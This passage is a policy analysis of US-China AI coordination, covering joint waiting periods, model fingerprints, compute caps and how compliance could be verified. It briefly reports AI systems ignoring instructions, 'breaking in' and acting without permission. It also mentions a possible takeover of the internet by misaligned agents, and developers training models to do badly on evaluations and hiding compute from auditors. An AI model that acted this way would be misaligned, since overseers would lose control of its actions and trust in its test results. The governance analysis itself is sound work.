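China is adding to these rules. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, another issue of Concordia's newsletter, describes an official report on standards for AI agents, systems that act with little supervision. The report focuses on data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Standards like these are usually voluntary until a regulator makes them a condition of registration.

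### Keeping control of AI systems

It is much harder to say which developers are more careful about losing control of their systems. The index's "existential safety" grade covers a company's strategy and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. The three leaders scored higher because they do more research, but the reviewers found that none of them had an explicit safety strategy. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement.

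Concordia runs its own tests of leading models from several countries, including China and the United States. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. These are trends across the field, so they don't show that Chinese developers are worse.

Chinese institutions have given loss of control over AI a lower priority, though this may be changing. *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but gave this medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for better measures against loss of control, and by September China's AI regulator had also flagged the risk.

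There is a little direct evidence about how Chinese models behave. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in controlled tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But the most serious losses of control that companies disclosed in 2026 were by American models, whose break-ins led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training. The index mentions an Alibaba agent that acted without permission, and reviewers credited Alibaba with handling the incident properly.

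These incidents show that strong safety teams haven't kept the leading American developers in full control of their systems, which leaves less room than critics may assume for rivals to be worse. They don't show that American developers are less careful than those rivals. American developers have more capable models, give those models more chances to act on their own, and disclose more of their incidents. If one company has ten incidents and reports eight, while another has twenty and reports two, the first looks four times as bad even though the second had twice as many.

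Being behind may also make a developer somewhat safer. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces unexpected dangers, the Americans will probably meet them first. Chinese officials could then react before their own companies reach the same point. This works only if American companies disclose their accidents, and only while China is behind. A Chinese developer that caught up during an American wait would lose this warning and still have less experience of controlling such systems.

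The evidence therefore supports a *k* above 1 much better for misuse than for loss of control. This weakens the critics' case, because Amodei's waiting period mainly addresses loss of control.

### The government behind the developer

A developer with excellent safeguards could still hand its government a dangerous tool. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) discusses how the Chinese state could use advanced AI for war, surveillance, censorship and influence abroad. Some models already have built-in censorship. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, so Western and Chinese officials may want different things even when both talk about safety.

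The most serious version of this worry is that authoritarian rule could become permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, and some have fallen when those people refused orders. A ruler whose AI systems did this work would depend on far fewer people. If that happened in the country with the strongest AI, outsiders might be unable to stop it either.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that Chinese projects will run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first claim looks weaker after the summer's break-ins. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the second claim more than he demonstrates it. Drones also need factories, minerals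 and trained soldiers, so a slightly better model may not win a war. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

This is the main argument on the other side. If nobody can control the system, it matters little who built it. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the builder loses control, the same for both countries, and a probability *q* that China builds it first. Count a controlled American system as 1, and both a controlled Chinese system and a loss of control as 0. The expected value is then

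(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Cutting *p* by one percentage point justifies a rise in *q* of about (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) points. With *q* at 20%, that is 0.9 points if *p* is 10%, 1.6 if *p* is 50%, and 8 if *p* is 90%. So someone who thinks control will probably fail should accept a much larger increase in the risk of China winning, for the same gain in safety, than someone who thinks control is nearly solved, even if both regard a Chinese victory as a complete disaster.

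The calculation assumes that an American victory is good as long as the system stays under control. The index's reviewers saw reasons to doubt this. American companies, including Anthropic, have dropped earlier bans on military work, and AI-assisted targeting was prominent in the war with Iran. Katzke and Futerman worry that a few people in charge of superintelligence could escape democratic restraint, and that worry applies to Washington too. This suggests counting a controlled American system as somewhat less than 1. The two governments still aren't equivalent, because American courts, elections and newspapers can check the people in charge.

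### Is China running the same race?

Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, that Chinese developers care less than American ones about when human-level AI will arrive or about starting a loop of self-improvement, and more about useful applications. This conflicts with the objection to waiting, which usually assumes that both countries are racing to build superintelligence. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits Tse's account. It set targets for how widely the economy should use AI, including more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Chang Che's *There Is No A.I. "Race"* (2026), an essay in The New Yorker, adds that the first to innovate rarely wins.

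If Tse is right, a race response is less likely. A company that wants its software in more factories has little reason to cut safety work because Anthropic is waiting to use a new model in its research, though the company might still pick up Anthropic's customers.

There is evidence against his view, though. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its index partly because of the company's sustained investment in superintelligence-level research, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as a goal in September 2025. Chinese companies also have far fewer chips than American ones, which may partly explain their interest in applications. If an American wait or weaker export controls brought the frontier within reach, some of them might well start to race for it.

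A developer that follows the leaders can end up with dangerous AI without aiming for superintelligence. Within months, Z.AI matched much of what Mythos Preview could do, whatever Z.AI's long-term goal was. A Chinese company that copies each American advance because customers want it would reach the same dangerous abilities a few months later, perhaps without having planned to.

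## How could countries write and check a joint waiting period?

If Chinese developers had to wait whenever American ones did, an American wait would no longer give them a chance to catch up. But each government would have to believe that the other country's developers were waiting. How easily a government could check this depends on what developers have to delay. Anyone can see a public release. Other countries may be able to infer the start of a large training run from the chips and electricity it uses, but they have almost no way of seeing when a company's researchers start using a new model.

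### What outsiders can see

A wait before release is the easiest kind to check, but it still isn't easy. The release date is public, but only the developer knows when it finished the model, so a company in a hurry could falsely claim to have finished two months ago.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a way round this. The developer sends an auditor a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that software computes from its exact parameters, and the clock starts that day. The fingerprint tells the auditor nothing about how the model works. But changing even one parameter produces a different fingerprint, so a developer can't file one early for a model it is still training. On release day, an inspector recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two. If the auditor had published it, anyone could do this for an open-weight model,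 which would make most Chinese releases easier to check than American ones. For a closed model, the inspector would need access to the developer's servers.

A wait before training is harder to check. Satellites can find a site large enough for a frontier run, but its chips could instead be serving customers or running thousands of small experiments. Another country would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building to reliably tell a frontier run from these other uses.

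If a waiting period covers research use, an outsider couldn't notice a developer switching from model A to model B, because the new model would write code on the same chips in the same building. annawang proposes this kind of wait. Nobody could use a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for anything except safety testing until a set number of days after the developer filed the checkpoint's fingerprint. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Developers could keep training during the wait, because banning that would give them a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. An auditor could release a named checkpoint early in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could stop it.

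Fingerprints establish the age of the models a developer admits to using, but they can't reveal a model it never filed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody monitors. So even a rule about dates needs an account of all the company's compute.

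| Wait before | What another country can see from outside | What it has to learn from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The release date | When the developer finished the model |
| Training | Large sites, and perhaps their power use | Whether the chips are training a new model |
| Research use | Almost nothing | Which model each research job uses, and what all the chips are doing |

A waiting period before release is the easiest kind to check, but it does the least to slow AI research, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

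### A halt enforced through chips

The most detailed draft of an international agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would run it through an executive council, and each would keep its own means of checking on the other.

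The draft measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. These limits are low enough that the draft would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

To enforce the limits, members would have to find existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. They would reach 10^22 in about a week, so small groups of chips could still do some work that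 is supposed to need approval.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say they regret but consider necessary. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would be enough to produce a model that needs 10^24 today, and the limits would be useless. A single discovery could have the same effect with less warning. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

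Member countries would check on research by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also confirm that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and on the machines that make them. Those that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Such threats make some sense if the alternative is extinction, but they would be far out of proportion if a company had only used a model 30 days early.

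The MIRI draft would stop frontier development instead of spacing it out, so it has no waiting period. Restrictions would end only when governments had good evidence that developers could build superintelligence safely, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years. But a waiting period could come before the halt. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building, and a 60-day wait with shared fingerprints would be a plausible early stage. It would also help build the monitoring that a later halt would need.

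### A slowdown in the open

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let frontier development continue. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the plan as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries scale up slowly, perhaps over a decade instead of a single year.

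*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises the sequence:

1. Governments develop ways to check on each other without relying on trust, which takes one to two years. They bring 98.5% of AI chips under tracking at audited data centres called "whitesites".
2. In the early 2030s, developers scale up AI rapidly under this monitoring.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause when their models match human geniuses, and use the time for alignment research.
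4. They then put millions of these models to work, with superintelligence following in 2040.

The plan assumes that governments have about ten years before someone can assemble enough compute without being noticed.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify what they were doing, without a global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox explain this in their summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators. About 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

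Some chips would still escape monitoring. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. How worrying that is depends on whether other projects keep advancing. Under Plan A, the open projects do, with at least 70 times as much compute as a hidden project, so the hidden project should fall further behind. Under MIRI's halt, nobody is moving ahead of it, and 1.5 million H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 11 minutes. This is why Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just their share.

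A short waiting period is closer to Plan A in this respect. The declared projects would slow down but not stop, so a small hidden project couldn't easily overtake them, and the checks could be less strict than those for a halt. The bigger danger is that a leading developer ignores the wait at its main declared site, where it has the most compute.

The two proposals also differ on research. Plan A tries to hold back better algorithms, but it requires companies to make their ideas public so that nobody can hide a breakthrough. In comments on the plan's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, and suggested restricting publication and stationing Chinese and American researchers in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know the method, and either could run it in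 secret. Neither publishing the research nor restricting it seems like a good answer. But this is mainly a problem for agreements that have to last for years, and a waiting period could leave publication rules as they are.

Plan A ties its mid-2030s pause to a single level of AI ability, not to each new model. A wait after each new model would fit best in the scaling phase before that pause, when inspectors could use it to examine the model before it helped build the next one.

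### Why Amodei starts with evaluators

Amodei's September plan contains far less detail about treaties, but companies could begin it immediately. In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and their governments help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify the other side's compliance. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order.

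Amodei puts evaluators first partly because a company can let them in without a law, a treaty or an antitrust exemption. They also make the later steps possible. If a company promises to wait 60 days before using a model in research, a competitor has little reason to rely on that promise unless it can tell whether the company has kept it. An evaluator who can read the company's internal logs is in a good position to find out. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

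The September plan set no interval. The American waiting period that Amodei proposed in November belongs to the second step, and a joint one would extend it to the third. He has not said that he wants China to adopt the same rule, and the November essay combines safety cooperation with continued export controls. He welcomes the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed on with China in September. The two governments could use it to send each other fingerprints and ask about suspicious activity, though it can't verify anything.

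The AI Futures Project has given some support to putting the domestic steps first. In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but a month later Lifland and colleagues wrote that it might be good to regulate at home first and then expand the rules abroad.

China has little reason to believe evaluators whom Anthropic pays or the American government licenses. The United States would have similar doubts about evaluators whom China appointed to watch DeepSeek. Each government would want its own people inside the other country's companies, or at least people it had helped to choose, but those companies would then be showing their most valuable secrets to a rival power.

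### Waits or compute caps

Instead of a wait, countries could agree on a compute cap, which limits the share of a developer's processing power that goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how one might work. The developer logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the data involved. It sorts the jobs by whether they improve capabilities and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it didn't class as capabilities work. An outside auditor checks the figures. In the paper's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of the developer's compute to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

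In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. That is several times the delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait, although the two estimates use slightly different milestones. A longer wait would narrow the gap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waits or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait does more in the long run.

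A cap on the percentage of compute used for research gets looser as total compute grows. Suppose a company cuts its research share from 66% to 15% while its total compute doubles every nine months. After about 19 months, it has as much compute for research as it did before the cut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which the growth rate of AI abilities is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. In that model, a fixed percentage would delay progress once, and then progress would return to its old pace. To keep slowing progress, the agreement would have to lower the percentage every year or limit the growth of research compute directly. The model leaves out the case that worries Amodei most, in which AI speeds up research without extra chips, though a waiting period would at least limit which AI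 does that research.

A cap on the share of compute used for research would also be hard to negotiate between countries with unequal compute. If the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, a 15% cap lets it use nine times as much for research. China might prefer an equal amount for each country. But if China used 15% of its own compute for research, matching that amount would limit the United States to less than 2% of its compute for research. A 60-day wait would be the same length for both, although the country that gets more research help from its new models would lose more by waiting.

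Inspectors would see a good deal of a company's business under either rule. To check a wait, they need the fingerprints, the dates and a record of which model did each job. To check a cap, they also have to judge what each job was for, which means looking at research plans. A Chinese inspector in San Francisco would learn much more from checking a cap, so a wait is somewhat better suited to an agreement between rivals.

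The purpose of a job is also the easiest part of a cap to misjudge. A company could describe an experiment as safety research or product development when it mainly makes the next model better. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that holds up even when companies reframe their work to avoid it. Where they are unsure, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company couldn't use its freed chips for safety work.

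Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have a strong incentive to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the rules allow. The logs would not include research done on somebody else's computers.

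If a waiting period applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count. annawang therefore proposes comparing each new checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait, so that small improvements add up until they trigger the rule. Someone would still have to choose the tests and decide how big a difference matters, and a developer could train a model to do badly on those tests.

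*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests backing up a cap on research compute with a separate limit on the size of any single training run. Countries could back up a research wait in the same way. A developer secretly using its newest model for research would eventually want to train a much larger successor, and other countries would be more likely to notice that training run than the research.

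### Which checks exist in late 2026

To verify a joint waiting period, inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners say and that no large undeclared ones exist. Progress on one of these tasks doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

| Method | What it would check | State in December 2026 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprints | When a developer finished a model | The software is standard, but no international auditor exists | Probably months |
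| Chip registries | Where the chips are | Sales and export records cover some chips | Probably months for new chips, longer for old ones |
| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip is doing, or where it is | Early versions, not secure enough for a treaty | Probably one to two years or more |
| Data-centre inspection | What a site is doing | People could inspect now, but tools to check jobs without exposing secrets aren't ready | Months for people, one to two years for tools |
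| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company keeps its commitments | At work in Anthropic, with no equivalent between countries | Exists at home |

The one-to-two-year figure comes from Plan A's estimate for its verification technology, and the shorter times are rough guesses. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, say the science of verification is at an early stage and it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. Harack (2025) is more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which outlines workable approaches and argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a threat to national security.

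Chip registries are perhaps the most important item in the table. On-chip mechanisms could report what a chip is doing without an inspector present, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could probably get round them if nobody knew where the chips were, for example by refusing to update a chip's software. The researchers would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and relax this requirement as the technology improved.

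In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary from 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) disclaims expertise but concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. Shutting them down is a rather crude method that could work for a long halt, but not for Amodei's kind of waiting period, during which the chips keep serving customers.

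AI may eventually help enforce agreements, but *Plan A by AI 2040* expects these abilities to be weak when a deal has to start. In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the best verification tools will arrive after the danger they are meant to address.

The two countries could set up a more modest arrangement now. Each could require its own developers to wait and to file fingerprints with a national auditor, and the auditors could exchange them. Evaluators inside the companies could report violations to their own government. These measures would catch a developer that released a model too early, and perhaps one that cheated over its employees' objections, but not a government that was helping its own company cheat.

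### Who has to join

The number of countries needed depends mostly on how long the restriction lasts. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the frontier. Lifland expects a 60 to 90 day wait to cause a delay of a few months, which is well under two years. A halt lasting decades would give developers in other countries time to catch up, which is why MIRI wants nearly every country in its agreement.

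An agreement between the United States and China might therefore be enough to stop anyone else from catching up during a short wait. But their own developers could still work in other countries, which have received about 18% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, according to figures from Bogaart and colleagues. A rule that applies to a company wherever it trains would deal with much of this problem, but it would be easier to enforce if the countries that host the data centres shared their records.

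Countries that make chips have the most influence over the rest. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory those chips need, and the factories depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this dependence on one very specific supply chain a significant source of leverage. Plan A would include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, which in practice means the two superpowers and perhaps four or five others. Including Taiwan would be awkward because Beijing doesn't accept it as a state, so it might have to take part through its export rules without signing anything.

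These chip-making countries are all democracies, so Amodei's second step could, in principle, already bring most of the world's supply of new frontier chips under common rules. That would make it hard for a developer to move to a country outside the group. But a coalition without China, the main foreign rival, wouldn't make a Chinese developer wait before using a model it had trained on chips it already owned.

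Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues for including more countries than just democracies. It proposes a United Nations General Assembly process on verification before the next major leap in capability, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. It would also give a body with wider legitimacy the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. The exposed states have a claim to be heard, since an accident could harm them as much as anyone. But new frontier models arrive every few months, and several would probably be released before more than 190 countries could reach an agreement. The governments of the two countries with the leading developers could start a waiting period and invite others to join later.

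### Leaving the agreement

Neither government is likely to promise to wait under all circumstances, so the agreement would need an exit clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave after three months' notice. For a waiting period, the notice should be at least as long as the wait. If the wait were 90 days and the notice only 30, a country could announce its departure on the day its leading developer finished a new model, and the developer could use that model 60 days early. With 90 days' notice, leaving would not let the developer use that model any sooner, and the other country would have three months to prepare.

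A country would also want to be able to end its wait much sooner if it caught the other side cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that threat keeps both firms pacing. However, an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use might come from a surge in customers rather than a secret training run, and an agreement that collapsed at every such signal wouldn't last long. The parties could allow, say, 14 days for inspection before either could suspend the wait. They might also allow a shorter wait if a developer outside the agreement came close to the frontier.

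The form of restriction affects how dangerous a sudden exit would be. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that holding back training compute leads to rapid progress later only if governments suddenly lift the restriction or developers evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. A developer that leaves a 90-day research wait has only a few months of forgone progress to recover, and recovering it would take time. A developer that leaves a cap can move chips from customers to research almost overnight. A long halt leaves the most to recover, especially if companies keep building data centres during it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls such unused potential "dry tinder" and warns that a badly managed slowdown could end in a faster and more dangerous takeoff.

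MIRI's draft has this problem because it allows existing chips to keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, whereas doing so could take a decade or more if members had dismantled their chips and chip factories. Plan A is meant to discourage a sudden exit by putting each side's newest computers on territory the other side can reach, so a country that left might lose the machines it needed to win. A waiting period probably doesn't need such drastic measures, since leaving early would gain a country a few months at most.

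## Would the United States and China wait together, and does waiting first help?

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither country seems to have offered to slow its developers. The best clues to whether China would join a wait are its officials' and scholars' objections and past cases in which one power stopped a dangerous activity before its rivals did.

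### What the two governments have agreed

The latest round of talks grew out of a May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, and Scott Bessent leads the American side. On 8 September he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, points out that Bessent's answer depends on what China does, so Chinese cooperation might change it.

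The report recommended that the two governments set up an emergency line and a regular working group on pacing, agree on a definition of a genuine security threat, declare that research on controlling AI should be public, and have their presidents issue a joint statement about loss of control.

On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Trump and Xi agreed to the alert channel at their Washington summit later that week and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs. The alert channel matches the emergency line the think tank proposed, and the dialogue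 resembles its proposed working group. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to next exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

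The exchange on testing comes closest to a waiting period. Neither government has to delay anything for now, but if both ran similar tests, they could later agree on a minimum time for running them.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include a joint wait, but the outline doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

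### What Chinese officials and scholars object to

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He was objecting to the essay's treatment of China, and didn't say whether slowing down was a good idea.

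On 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, the Commerce Ministry responded to American accusations of distillation. It called distillation a common practice that American companies use too, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In the same statement, which Beijing Review reproduced in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI as an equal.

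A more direct rejection of a slowdown came at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei's second essay. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) relayed the remark from the South China Morning Post. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the speed of development, rather than a handful of chief executives. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and freedom to innovate.

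These positions leave more room for a waiting period than the headlines suggest. An AI system that helps design its own successor could reasonably fall under Gao's exception. Aviation regulators also make manufacturers wait, since airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until regulators certify it. But certification doesn't stop the manufacturer from using what it has learned to design the next aircraft, and Amodei wants to delay the equivalent step in AI. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. That sounds like a reason to test for longer.

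Chinese scholars also doubt the motives of the Americans who want a slowdown. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, notes that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares three days before its June essay on slowing down, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after it. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua says Amodei wants to protect his company from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argues that a company gains influence and a higher valuation once people see it as strategic infrastructure.

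Global Times is a state newspaper and chooses experts who support the government's position, but Sacks made a similar charge in Washington. A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Still, China's negotiators have little reason to trust what an American company says about its motives.

The Fudan analysis also raises practical doubts. Nuclear treaties covered weapons whose technology was fairly stable, whereas developers could produce several generations of AI models while diplomats were still negotiating. That pace is a serious problem for a treaty that lists particular dangerous capabilities, but less of a problem for a fixed wait after every major model, because negotiators wouldn't need to rewrite the rule each time. The analysis adds that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also develop AI, though few of them have enough compute to reach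 the frontier. A harder problem is that eight American technology firms agreed in May to put their AI on classified military networks, which Chinese inspectors are unlikely ever to have access to.

Several AI experts in mainland China and Hong Kong have favored slowing down. They supported the 2023 open letter and called the rate of progress "too fast", according to South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party also has reason to worry, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Center suspects that Beijing feels in control of Chinese developers and is more afraid of an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, China should welcome an American waiting period, but it could do so without joining.

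### Chip controls and containment

The United States can wait alone more safely if Chinese developers have fewer chips, because that makes it harder for them to catch up. But the controls that keep chips from them also make China less willing to wait.

Amodei wants both to restrict China's access to AI technology and to cooperate with it. He wrote in September that global pacing would require working with China, and that restricting chips and distillation could "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Global Times, calls this combination contradictory. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) cites Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan, who argues that AI governance should not be used to lock in existing advantages. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society,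 quoted by Castillo and Chan, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's compute.

The objection's main point is sound. If China is seven months behind and both countries wait equally long, China is still seven months behind afterwards. If chip controls slow China down during the wait, it falls further behind. And if the United States is going to wait anyway, China does better in the race by not waiting, because it can then gain about two months on the United States by the time AI can automate AI research. China would give up that gain only if it feared an accident or wanted something else from Washington.

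The two policies can easily conflict, as they did in November. The American rule on remote access to chips, which Bessent's own department had helped write, took effect on the 19th, the second day of the Shenzhen summit at which Trump and Xi were due to advance their AI dialogue.

Several people in China told the Asia Society that American limits on compute can also make Chinese AI less safe, according to its *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A laboratory short of chips presumably has few to spare for safety tests. But the people making this argument also want the chips. The report also describes Chinese frontier laboratories as generally treating safety as a matter of compliance, so they might use any extra chips to build bigger models.

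The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reports that Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, argues that more pressure on Chinese models would backfire, because Chinese developers would stop organising their work around catching up with closed American models. If she is right, harsher controls could weaken one argument for waiting alone, which is that followers slow down when the leader they copy slows down.

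Rivals can cooperate on one danger while restricting trade. Western countries limited technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms treaties with it. But the Soviet Union accepted the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when its forces roughly matched American ones, whereas a joint wait would require China to agree to stay behind the United States in AI.

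A post by the state broadcaster CCTV shortly before the September talks set out two principles that observers read as Beijing's conditions. The United States would have to separate real security threats from technological competition, and show that any rules worked on its own companies before asking China to follow them. An American law that made Anthropic and OpenAI wait, with outside auditors checking that they did, would largely meet the second condition. The first is much harder to meet, because Washington calls the chip controls a security measure and Beijing calls them competition.

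### Threatening to throttle trade

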